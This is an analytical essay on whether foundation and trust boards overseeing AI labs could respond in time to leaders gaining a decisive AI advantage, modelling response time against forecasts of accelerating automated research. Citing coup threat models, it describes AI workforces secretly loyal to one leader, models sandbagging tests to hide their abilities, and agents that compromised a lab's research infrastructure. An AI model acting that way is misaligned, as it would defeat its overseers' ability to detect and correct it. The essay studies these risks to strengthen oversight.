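# Whether foundation boards could act quickly enough to check leaders holding a decisive AI advantage

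## Foundation ownership and the question of speed

An industrial foundation is a self-governing non-profit body that has no owners and controls a company. Many legal writers prefer the name enterprise foundation. Such foundations are most common in northern Europe, especially Denmark, where Thomsen and Kavadis (2022) estimate in *Enterprise Foundations* that foundation-owned companies make up about half the value of the stock market. Carlsberg, Robert Bosch, Rolex and the Indian Tata Group all belong to foundations or similar trusts. Nobody can buy a foundation or vote out its board from outside, so the form has attracted people who want to bind a company to a purpose other than profit.

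Bodies of roughly this kind oversee two of the leading developers of artificial intelligence. The OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes the directors of the company that makes ChatGPT. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors of Anthropic, which makes Claude. If a lab's AI systems improved so fast that the chief executive and a few colleagues could soon ignore competitors, regulators and courts, the foundation or trust might have to restrain them. It would have the legal right to replace directors, and through them the chief executive, but it is uncertain whether it could do so in time. Industrial foundations developed as owners of companies in businesses such as beer, shipping and medicines, where a few months' delay seldom does lasting harm.

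The matter became pressing when Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing on October 26, 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) identified the core business plan as "closing the loop", which means getting AI systems to build better ones. On this reading, the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. The listing also brings in shareholders who want a return, and ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) described the coming pressure for profit as a test of the company's founding commitment.

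### How the legal form works

The founder is usually an entrepreneur near the end of their career who gives a controlling block of shares to a new foundation instead of selling it or leaving it to heirs. In Denmark the gift is irrevocable, which Thomsen (2018), in *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, treats as the feature that sets industrial foundations apart from co-operatives and family trusts. The foundation can end only through bankruptcy or, in theory, by order of the state.

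Danish law requires a foundation to have a charter that states its purpose, its capital, the number of board members and how they take office. Most charters pair a business aim with a charitable one. Hansmann and Thomsen (2018), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, give the Hempel Foundation's charter as typical. The foundation's first purpose is to keep the Hempel companies financially sound. It may spend profits on culture, science or humanitarian work only once it has done so.

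The founder chooses the first board. After that, the board is normally self-perpetuating, meaning its members elect their own successors. There are exceptions. For example, the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters appoints the whole board of the Carlsberg Foundation. In either case, the members owe their duty to the foundation and its charter, and no shareholder can remove them.

The foundation board sits above a separate company board, so three groups of people are involved. The overseers are the members of the foundation board, or the trustees where a trust takes the foundation's place. The company board is made up of the operating company's directors, some or all of whom the overseers elect. Management is the chief executive and the other executives who run the company day to day. According to Thomsen, the overseers at a minimum choose the company's directors and ratify mergers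 and new share issues, and most also want to approve the overall strategy and the choice of chief executive. At some companies the same people sit on both boards, and at others the boards have no members in common. Thomsen measures this separation as "managerial distance", a term from his earlier work with Henry Hansmann.

The Danish state supervises foundations lightly. Officials check that a foundation obeys the law and its charter, and they must approve any change to the charter. They can replace board members after gross violations, though Hansmann and Thomsen knew of only one recent case, in which someone had created a foundation to evade creditors. They cannot intervene in business decisions. Eldar and Orberg (2025), in *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, found that authorities in most of Europe may likewise remove a foundation's directors but may not overturn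 its company's decisions. Danish officials would therefore have no say over how the company used a new technology, so long as the foundation kept to its charter.

Novo Nordisk, which makes diabetes and obesity drugs, is a good example of the whole chain. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns all of Novo Holdings, a holding company that has 28.1% of Novo Nordisk's shares and 77.3% of the votes, according to Novo Holdings' latest figures. The two percentages differ because each A share carries ten votes and each B share carries one. Novo Holdings has every A share, and the foundation's articles forbid their sale, according to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance*. Investors in Copenhagen and New York can trade the B shares freely but cannot gain control by buying them.

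The foundation's board has ten members. According to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *FAQ*, sitting members elect seven of them for one-year terms, up to the age of 75, and employees of the group elect the other three. The board's decisions reach Novo Nordisk through several steps. The foundation chooses the board of Novo Holdings. Novo Holdings votes its shares at Novo Nordisk's general meeting, which elects the company board, and the company board hires or dismisses the chief executive. The foundation has two representatives on the company board, but under the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Novo Group Governance Principles*, nobody may normally sit on both the foundation's board and the company's board at once.

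### Why overseers tend to be slow

Foundation boards meet on a schedule. The Carlsberg Foundation's *The board's work* (2025) gives nine to eleven meetings a year, or one every five or six weeks. The agenda and papers go out a week ahead, so a problem that comes up after that may have to wait for the next meeting. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Foundation Governance* (2020) gave a minimum of four ordinary meetings a year, or one every three months, plus some extra meetings on strategy. If AI progress ran ten times faster than it does now, AI would advance about as much in the five weeks between two Carlsberg meetings as it now does in a year.

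Boards can make decisions between scheduled meetings. The Carlsberg Foundation allows its members to decide particularly urgent matters in writing and record the decision in the minutes at the next meeting. This procedure removes most of the wait, provided someone has told the members that the matter is urgent.

Seeking consensus also adds delay. In its published principles, the Carlsberg board promises to "always seek consensus" and to stand behind each decision as a united board, even when members disagree. This is sensible for people who must work together for years, but it also lets a single doubter hold up a decision. An accusation against a chief executive will usually leave at least one member in doubt, especially in the first days, when there is little evidence.

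Overseers are also part-time. Hansmann and Thomsen found that Danish foundation board members were 64 on average, nearly ten years older than directors of investor-owned companies, and concluded that most seats are end-of-career positions. Members receive a fixed fee that does not depend on the company's success. An ordinary member of the Carlsberg Foundation's board received 475,000 kroner for 2024. Besides overseeing the company, the Carlsberg board judges applications for research grants, and its members sit on the boards of a research laboratory, a history museum and another foundation.

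Deference to management is partly deliberate. In *Engaged Ownership in the Novo Group Objectives and Principles*, the Novo Nordisk Foundation committed to acting "fully at an arm's length" of the companies' operations. Hansmann and Thomsen argue that a board close to daily business is easier for executives to lobby and more likely to share their overconfidence and groupthink, so a more distant board may judge more objectively. But overseers who stay out of operations know less about them and rely on briefings. At the Novo group, these have come largely through meetings, several times a year, between the foundation's chair and vice chair and the companies' chairs, so the foundation could miss anything management was doing that those chairs did not know about.

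Foundation owners plan over decades. The Carlsberg Foundation has controlled its brewery since the 1880s, and half of the 110 foundation-owned companies that Hansmann and Thomsen studied had been owned that way for more than fifty years. An owner that never intends to sell can wait, since it can usually correct a poor strategy the following year. Waiting seems to do little commercial harm, since foundation-owned companies earn on average about as much as comparable ones. But Pisani (2025), in *Danish Industrial Foundations*, warns that freedom from short-term pressure can turn into bureaucratic inertia, and Thomsen and Kavadis call passivity a latent risk of boards that appoint their own members.

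Most of this evidence on pace comes from the foundations' own accounts of their routine, which is a poor guide to how a frightened board behaves. The Novo Nordisk Foundation broke with its routine in November 2025, when it suspended several of its arm's-length rules so that its own chair could become chair of Novo Nordisk. The accounts do show how a board would start out in a crisis, with members who rarely meet in person, hear about the company indirectly, and are used to having time.

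### How OpenAI and Anthropic differ from the model

The AI labs have adopted parts of foundation ownership for a different purpose. Eldar and Orberg distinguish non-profits that control a company for income, as at Novo Nordisk, from those that control a company to make it pursue a social mission, and they place OpenAI in the second group. A foundation that depends on dividends mostly wants what the company's managers want, a prosperous company, but a mission-driven board has to be ready to stop something profitable. Eldar and Orberg add that American law provides few safeguards against outside investors who would prefer that the board not intervene.

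Ownership and powers also differ. The OpenAI Foundation held 26% of the company's equity after a restructuring in October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. That is close to the Novo foundation's stake in Novo Nordisk, but OpenAI's overseers do not need to win a shareholder vote. The foundation alone can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that tracks the restructuring. The restructuring also left nearly the same people on both boards, so managerial distance is small. Anthropic's trust has no economic stake in the company and elects only a majority of the directors. In October 2026 it had four of the seven seats, one of them vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Its trustees choose their own successors, as Danish overseers do. However, Anthropic explained in 2023 that large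 enough supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The plan for the company's stock-market listing also gives the seven co-founders a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Both companies are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance the interests of shareholders and other people affected with a stated public purpose. Google, Meta and Elon Musk's AI company have no comparable body above their boards.

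### Information, speed of decision and enforcement

A decisive advantage is a lead in AI capability large enough that its holder could override rivals, regulators and the state. Operational control is practical command of a lab's staff, computing power, access credentials and model weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI system). Legal authority, by contrast, comes from a charter or share certificate. In an ordinary company, different people rarely hold the two for long. A dismissed chief executive who refuses to leave still needs employees, banks and suppliers to cooperate, and most of them will want to know who is legally in charge. That check is weaker where AI systems do much of the employees' work, because the systems run for whoever holds the credentials.

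The time that matters is the response time, which runs from a dangerous act by management to the moment when the overseers' decision takes practical effect. It has three parts:

response time = time to find out + time to decide + time to take effect

The overseers succeed only if the total delay is shorter than the time management needs to gain a decisive advantage or otherwise escape their control. Because the delays add up, shortening one helps little while another stays long. A board that can meet within an hour gains little if it learns of the act three months late. Each delay therefore needs its own test.

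Overseers can act in time only if they learn enough, early enough, to see that something is wrong. A lab can deploy a model internally without releasing it to the public, so outsiders may have nothing to observe. Overseers who rely on management's briefings are then asking the people they oversee to report on themselves. They would learn of problems sooner if staff could report to them directly, or if outside evaluators had access to the unreleased models.

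Once a foundation's board learns of a problem, how quickly it can decide depends on notice periods, quorum rules, the majority required, and how long members with other jobs need to read technical evidence and trust it. Overlap with the company's board can help, because directors who sit on both need less background. It can also hinder a decision if the chief executive is one of the people who must make it.

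The Danish model offers least guidance on enforcement, because its overseers have seldom had to worry that a dismissed executive would keep control of the company. A valid vote can remove a chief executive from office, but it doesn't change what the computers do until someone cancels credentials, secures the model weights and stops the running jobs. The engineers who can do this ordinarily report to the chief executive.

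## Scenarios and forecasts: how fast a lead could become decisive

A dismissed chief executive can keep running a lab only while enough people, or enough machines, follow their instructions. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how machines alone could become enough. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes power by using AI systems to do work that once needed many willing people. The report is mainly about heads of state, military officials or leaders of AI labs seizing whole countries. Its reasoning also applies inside a company, where a foundation board depends on staff to keep it informed and carry out its decisions.

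### Why people seeking power have needed help

In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson told Filan that a general who seizes the capital still needs civil servants, businesses and soldiers to cooperate in running the country. In Ghana, military rulers once faced such widespread discontent that they handed power back to a more democratic government. Davidson also drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers in a coup mostly want to be on the winning side. A plotter with a tenth of the army can therefore succeed if everyone else believes the outcome is already settled.

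Something similar can happen when a company's board and its chief executive fall out. Engineers, bankers and suppliers must guess who will be in charge next month, and their guesses help decide it. A clear legal right gives the board an advantage because most people expect the side with the law behind it to win, but that advantage shrinks as AI systems take over people's work.

### How AI could weaken a board

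Forethought's report lists three risk factors: AI workforces loyal to a leader, hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful capabilities. Here, a system is loyal to a person if it follows that person's instructions ahead of the law, the company's rules or anyone else's orders.

A lab could end up with a loyal workforce without anyone plotting to create one. In one of the report's illustrations, a lab builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but management successfully argues that these would harm productivity. The lab now has a workforce that will carry out legal but unethical orders, including some that would help a later seizure of power.

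In this story, the board loses the human engineers who might have refused a disturbing order or told a director about it. Those engineers would also have enforced an executive's dismissal by no longer taking the executive's instructions. AI systems do neither unless someone has designed them to. AI systems' obedience could in principle help a board if the lab had set them up to follow the company's lawful authority instead of one person, but somebody would have to arrange that before the dispute began.

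A hidden loyalty is harder to deal with because the system appears to serve the company while advancing one person's interests. Forethought points to experiments in which researchers built models that concealed their goals until they could act on them. In April 2025 it judged that slipping such a loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed would still be very difficult, because the training took a lot of technical work and the deception was easy to discover. Automated research would remove many of the colleagues who might notice. Detection methods could also improve, and the report leaves open whether concealment or detection would gain more. Auditors would be at a disadvantage if their AI tools were weaker than the lab's or the lab gave them too little access.

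A board that suspected a model was secretly loyal to the chief executive would probably ask for tests, but such a model could deliberately do badly on them to hide its abilities. Dismissing the chief executive would not solve the problem either, because the successor would inherit systems that still favoured the old leader and might rely on them for advice.

Exclusive access means a few people can use capabilities that nobody else has. Forethought expects this inside labs as well as between them. As models become more dangerous, a lab has good reason to limit which employees can use them, but a chief executive may be able to demand an exemption, for instance by citing productivity. Automation then reduces the number of researchers who need access. Staff cannot warn a board about a model they have never used, and in April 2025 no rule required labs to publish what their internally deployed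 models could do. The overseers would also get worse advice than the executives they were trying to judge.

These dangers all depend on AI far more capable than the models of April 2025, and those from loyal and secretly loyal systems also depend on governments and armed forces adopting such systems widely. The case for them rests on reasoning from the history of coups and on early laboratory demonstrations. It gives a board reason to ask how many employees its own power depends on. How soon that number could fall to zero depends on the pace of AI research.

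### Forecasts of automated AI research

The worry about pace comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next ones. A forecasting study by METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, described economic models in which this process compresses many years of progress into months, but noted that others doubt such dramatic effects. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports the same division among specialists at a workshop. Some saw the use of AI in research as a step towards full automation, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software.

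OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) says the company met its goal of having an automated "research intern" by that month. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The company backed this up with figures from its own research organisation. Until June 2026, its AI agents ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August the agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday, and the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computation a day at the prices customers pay. But people still decided what to work on, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. Over half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at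 least one human intervention. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up by less than these figures might suggest, because the hardest work to automate will take up more of researchers' time and computing power is limited. The interventions should reassure a board for the time being, since an engineer who has to correct an agent several times a day has some idea of what it is doing.

Three days later, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who was then joining the foundation's board, gave a much wider range in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026). He thought full automation of AI research could easily take anywhere from several months to several years. He also cited OpenAI as predicting that it might have the capabilities for full automation within 18 months. OpenAI's own wording is more modest, since its automated researcher is supposed to work under human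 supervision. This matters to a board because the supervisors could report what they see.

Christiano says that within six months of full automation, the world could see more progress in algorithms than in the nearly a decade since researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Nine years of progress in half a year would be a speed-up factor of 18, meaning that progress would run 18 times faster than a baseline, here the average pace over those nine years. That figure covers only algorithms, and it depends on the feedback loop being strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. Christiano calls the existing evidence on that point very uncertain.

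Christiano also put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These figures cover AI systems escaping human control altogether, not executives using obedient systems to escape their board's control, which could be more or less likely. Rapid acceleration would increase both risks.

Other insiders expect automation on a similar timescale. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that there was a 60% or greater chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028, which he described as a reluctant conclusion from public information. Forecasts from inside labs call for some caution, because labs that are raising money have an interest in seeming close to a breakthrough. However, recent measurements suggest that outside forecasters have been too conservative.

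### Measurements of pace

The closest outside look at the question is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen staff interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

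Their main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* describes the original, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time. On Anthropic's version, scores have climbed about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

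METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the evaluators found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. A factor of about 2 is still the best available estimate for any lab, because it comes from people who saw the data and took no payment from the company.

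A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in the working life of researchers, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of its training compute and the "compute multipliers" that better algorithms provide. The growth rates of the two factors add up:

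growth in capability = growth in training compute + growth in compute multipliers

Suppose training compute and the multipliers each used to contribute one unit a year, for a total of two. If training compute still contributes one, the multipliers must contribute three to double the total to four, which is three times their old rate. Cotra settles on a range of two to three times.

Producing better algorithms takes computing power for experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so making discovery two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much effective labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times, because easy ideas run out sooner when research speeds up. The estimate is rough, but Anthropic's staff have informally reported an uplift of about twelve times.

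Cotra compares the result to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day that passes outside. In the five weeks that a foundation board outside the bubble waits between meetings, researchers inside it would do almost a year of work. The models would advance by less, about ten weeks of progress at the old pace, because compute has not sped up as labour has. A board that looked only at model scores would underestimate how much work the company had done.

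Few people predicted even this much acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Someone who looked only at released models could still have argued that the pace had hardly changed, apart from a single jump. Data on internal models showed the acceleration, and overseers would need the same data to notice it in time.

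Specialists can also disagree about whether a company has crossed a threshold it set for itself. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is met when capabilities advance at twice their fastest sustained earlier rate and automation is a plausible cause. The company said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered an earlier set of models, agreed with the company that catastrophic risks were low in July, but found it plausible that the models had by then crossed an early-warning threshold. A board that waits until a threshold has clearly been crossed could lose weeks to this kind of disagreement.

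By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration, from idea to finished model, in Google DeepMind's AI research and development. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. Engineers may write code much faster without finishing the model much sooner if most of the development time is spent on other work.

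In late November the lab's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded less cautious. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) had reported in August that the lab's founder, Demis Hassabis, was giving up day-to-day control. Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement had been a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and in their faster release, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). Google had released four of these models between October 13 and November 18. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process ran without people, and he said people would continue to oversee it.

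The two accounts may be compatible. AI can help greatly with particular tasks before it speeds up the whole process, and releasing four variants of one model family in five weeks is a faster launch schedule, not necessarily faster progress. The October report deserves more weight as a measurement because it was designed to answer the question, although Google was assessing itself. Things may also have changed between the two accounts.

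### The case that no lab will get a decisive lead

Fast progress gives one lab a decisive advantage only if others fail to keep up, and so far the leading labs have stayed close together. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on Epoch's index, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place. Three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced in the same publication that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. By November 17, Epoch AI placed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with it.

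The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the eight points between 166 and 174 represent about seven months of progress. In cybersecurity, the best models that anyone can download match the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. If the leaders of one lab tried to use their systems against everyone else, their rivals could supply the government with systems nearly as good.

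A lead that stays the same in months can still grow in capability. Suppose one lab is three months ahead of its nearest rival and both follow the same path. At the baseline pace, the lead equals 3.5 index points. If the leader speeds up by a factor of 10 three months before the rival does, it will make 30 months of ordinary progress in those three months, or 35 points. The published scores also leave out stronger models that the leading labs have not released.

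Forethought expects the number of leading labs to fall because training costs are rising, the first lab to automate its research may pull ahead of the others, and governments may merge projects for security. It considers the danger much greater with one leading lab, but still serious with several.

Hardware shortages may also slow progress. In January 2026 Hassabis told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that shortages of parts such as high-bandwidth memory were limiting how quickly AI could scale. Even a lab with brilliant automated researchers must wait for chips to test their ideas. But Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has been doubling every nine months. METR's estimate of a doubled pace already reflects whatever shortages Anthropic faced, so these have not prevented a twofold speed-up, though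 they may well prevent a 10-fold or 18-fold one.

Physical and political action is slower than software. Factories and power stations take time to build, armed forces are cautious about new systems, and officials and voters don't change allegiance quickly. Forethought accepts that militaries will hesitate, but fears that competition or a crisis could rush them. On the other delays, it argues that very capable AI could also speed up physical work through robots and faster engineering. That seems right in the long run, but it is hard to see how AI could cut every such delay to days.

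These arguments make a sudden seizure of a country less likely. They are less reassuring for a foundation board, because a chief executive could escape the board's control long before they could resist the state. Suppose that AI systems do nearly all the work at a lab and answer only to its leaders. Even if the lab had close rivals and no military power, the board would have no employees through whom to enforce a vote to remove them. It would need a court to order the handover and police to carry out the order. People outside the company could still stop these leaders, but the board would have to persuade them to act, which takes time.

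### The timing condition

The last part of the response time, the wait for a decision to take effect, has a legal stage and a practical one, and different people are responsible for each. The overseers succeed if:

delay in learning + deliberation + legal steps + practical enforcement < time until leaders no longer need anyone who could stop them

Both sides of the condition start when management does something dangerous. The delay in learning ends when the overseers have enough evidence to take the matter seriously, which may be well after they hear the first rumour. Deliberation covers reading, questioning and arguing. The legal steps include giving notice, holding a valid vote and appointing someone to take over. Practical enforcement is the work engineers must then do on the systems.

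OpenAI's figures show that activity fell sharply on July 20, when the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. A lab can therefore stop a large part of its work quickly when management wants to. Limiting the use of one model, Astra, in August had a weaker effect. Within a week, the computing power devoted to models of that class fell by 59.2%, but other models took up about 85% of what this freed. A board that halted one model would therefore have to keep monitoring how the rest of the hardware was used.

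The right-hand side of the condition depends on how fast AI is improving. Let *R* be the total response time and *s* the speed-up factor. Let *P* be the progress that the leaders still need before they can do without other people, measured in days at the baseline pace. Some steps will take a fixed number of calendar days however good the AI becomes, such as construction or winning over officials, and *F* stands for these. If the fixed steps come after the research, the overseers are in time when:

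*R* < *P*/*s* + *F*

Much of the disagreement about decisive leads is about these quantities. People who expect an intelligence explosion think *s* will become large. Sceptics doubt this, or think *F* is large enough to give everyone time to react. For a board, *F* may be small, because its own staff could become dispensable without any construction or political campaign. *P* is the hardest to estimate, and could already be close to zero at a lab where a handful of people hold all the credentials.

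### A worked example

Suppose the overseers need 14 days to learn of a dangerous act, 7 days to deliberate, 1 day to complete the legal steps and 5 days to enforce the decision in practice, for a total of 27 days. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them at a real lab. At the baseline pace of 14 index points a year, the lab's models would gain about one point in 27 days (14 × 27/365).

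| Speed-up factor | Progress during the 27 days, at baseline pace | Gain on Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 days | about 1 point |
| 2 | 54 days | about 2 points |
| 10 | 270 days | about 10 points |

If AI progress sped up by a factor of 2, which is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic, the board would face a slightly better system at the end of its 27-day response than at the beginning. At a factor of 10, those 27 days would produce roughly nine months of progress. The resulting ten-point gain would be larger than the gap between Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2.

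Whether the board acts in time depends on *P*. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the leaders are 180 baseline days away from being able to do without their staff, and that AI can shorten every remaining step. The board needs 27 days. It has 180 days at the ordinary pace, 90 if AI speeds up the leaders' work by a factor of 2, and 18 at a factor of 10, which makes it nine days late. The board is too late at any factor above about 6.7. If the leaders also needed 30 days for steps that AI could not shorten, the board would have 48 days even at a factor of 10 and would act in time.

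The board that is nine days late would gain more from learning of the act sooner than from deliberating faster. If it decided in one day instead of seven, it would need 21 days in total and still be three days late. If it learned of the act after three days instead of fourteen, it would need 16 days and be in time. Overseers who heard of the act only at their next quarterly meeting, 90 days later, would need 103 days and be too late even at a factor of 2.

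The example also assumes a constant speed-up factor, but self-improvement would tend to raise it. If the factor rose evenly from 5 to 15 over the 27 days, total progress would still be 270 days' worth, but more than 60% of it would come in the second half. Delays at the end of the process, during the vote and enforcement, would then allow more progress than equally long delays at the start.

Index points are a poor measure of power. The index records how well models do on tests, and Bot Mutiny notes METR's own warning that the link between benchmark scores and wider real-world ability is uncertain. Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work to see whether AI could do its staff's jobs, and concluded "not yet". The measurements are also becoming less reliable as models improve, according to the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,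 Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch now produces better-founded uncertainty estimates for its scores, which matter a good deal when the difference is a single point.

Even a perfect score would leave out most of what a board needs to know, including how many copies of a model the lab could run, who held the credentials and whose instructions the systems followed. A one-point gain at a lab where only two or three people stood in the way might matter more than a ten-point gain at a lab where hundreds of engineers still had to approve each important step.

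## Statistical studies of foundation-owned companies

Nobody has measured how quickly a foundation board acts in an emergency. The nearest thing to systematic evidence is a group of statistical studies of foundation-owned companies, most of them Danish. Economists wrote these studies to settle an argument about profit, but the studies also cover how a foundation's closeness to its company affects its judgment and how readily such companies replace their managers.

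### Profit, survival and stable ownership

Economists expected foundation-owned companies to do badly. According to agency theory, the standard account of conflicts between owners and managers, managers need pressure from owners with money at stake, from possible hostile takeovers or from pay tied to results. A foundation's overseers face none of these pressures.

There is little evidence of the predicted failure. In *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, Schröder and Thomsen (2025) compared 97 listed foundation-owned companies with 199 family-owned and investor-owned companies of similar size in the same industries from 2001 to 2020. They counted a company as foundation-owned if a foundation was its largest owner and had at least 20% of the votes. After adjusting for size, debt, age and other differences, they found that the foundation-owned companies earned 2.4 to 2.8 percentage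 points more on their assets each year than the other companies, which averaged 10%.

Their results on acquisitions are more relevant to oversight, because unsupervised chief executives are known for buying other companies to build an empire. When a foundation-owned company announced an acquisition, its shares beat the market by an average of 1.4% over the surrounding eleven days, compared with 0.7% for the other companies. Investors apparently did not think these managers were acting unchecked.

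It is less clear whether foundation ownership causes the good results, since founders rarely give a failing company to a foundation. Schröder and Thomsen respond that the foundations in their sample had held their stakes for 44 years on average, and that no founder can see that far ahead. They also found that the companies that had passed to a foundation more than 45 years earlier performed best. But companies that survive that long under one owner would show good results even if the form of ownership did nothing for them. Schröder and Thomsen claim only that foundation ownership is financially competitive.

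Hansmann and Thomsen pointed out in 2018 that Danish comparisons have a further bias. Foreign companies often buy profitable Danish ones and delist them, whereas foundations generally refuse to sell, so the comparison group keeps losing some of its best companies. Hansmann and Thomsen also noted that small foundation-owned companies tend to do worse than their peers and large ones better.

The evidence for stable ownership is stronger. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, followed 394 Danish foundation-owned companies from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with about 50,000 others. The standard deviation of the largest owner's percentage stake over the period was 3.5 points lower under foundations than under other owners, and 2.6 points lower than in family firms. They also estimated that a foundation-owned company had a 30% chance of lasting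 more than 40 years, against 10% for other companies. Part of that gap arises because founders usually donate established companies. For an AI lab, such stability means that the overseers would still be in place when a crisis came, which is necessary to check the lab's leaders but is little evidence of what the overseers would do.

Industrial foundations have paid for part of this research. Schröder and Thomsen thank the Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk foundations, among others, and Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues disclosed in *Corrigendum* (2019) that nine foundations helped fund the study of long-term ownership. Steen Thomsen also co-wrote nearly all the studies discussed here. Some of the results are unflattering to foundations, so there is no sign that the funders dictated them, but a finding that appears in several of these papers has had less independent checking than the number of papers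 suggests.

Profit is a poor measure of how well a company serves a public mission, and ratings of environmental, social and governance performance are slightly better. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* describes a study of 28 countries in which foundation-owned companies scored about eight percentage points higher than others on such ratings. However, a lab could earn an excellent rating while its leaders were preparing to escape their board's control.

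### Managerial distance

Hansmann and Thomsen (2013), in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, asked whether a foundation's separation from its company affects results. They studied 113 Danish companies between 2003 and 2008, in each of which a foundation had more than half the votes, and gave one point for each of six features:

- **Board separation:** no more than two members of the foundation's board also sit on the company board.
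- **Outside ownership:** the foundation owns less than 100% of the company's shares.
- **Listed shares:** the remaining shares trade on a stock exchange.
- **Multiple companies:** the foundation owns more than one company.
- **Physical separation:** the foundation and the company have different addresses.
- **Charitable purpose:** the foundation's charter has a general charitable purpose, as opposed to a narrow one or none.

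The sum, from 0 to 6, is the company's managerial distance, which averaged about 2.2. Each feature is supposed to make the overseers see the company more as an outside investor would. For instance, a share price gives them a regular public valuation that management does not set, and a second company gives them something to compare the first with.

Hansmann and Thomsen then estimated an equation of this form:

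return on assets = *a* + *b* × distance + effects of size, debt, industry and year

Return on assets is profit before interest and tax as a percentage of everything the company owns. The estimate of *b* was 0.99 with a standard error of 0.34, so each extra point of distance went with about one more percentage point of return, with a plausible range of roughly 0.3 to 1.7. This is a large effect compared with the average company's return of 5.1%. Board separation mattered most, and was worth about two percentage points by itself. Charitable purpose explained the least. The measure of purpose was crude, but the result is a little discouraging for anyone who hopes that a mission's wording will restrain a company.

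Profit might have caused the distance, since a successful company can list its shares more easily and its foundation can afford to buy other businesses. Hansmann and Thomsen reconstructed 1998 distance scores for 84 companies and found that distance in 1998 predicted profit in 2003–2008, but profit in 1998 did not predict later distance. Foundation directors also told them that the structures had mostly come about by accident. This evidence makes reverse causation unlikely, though a capable founder could have left both a good company and a well-designed foundation.

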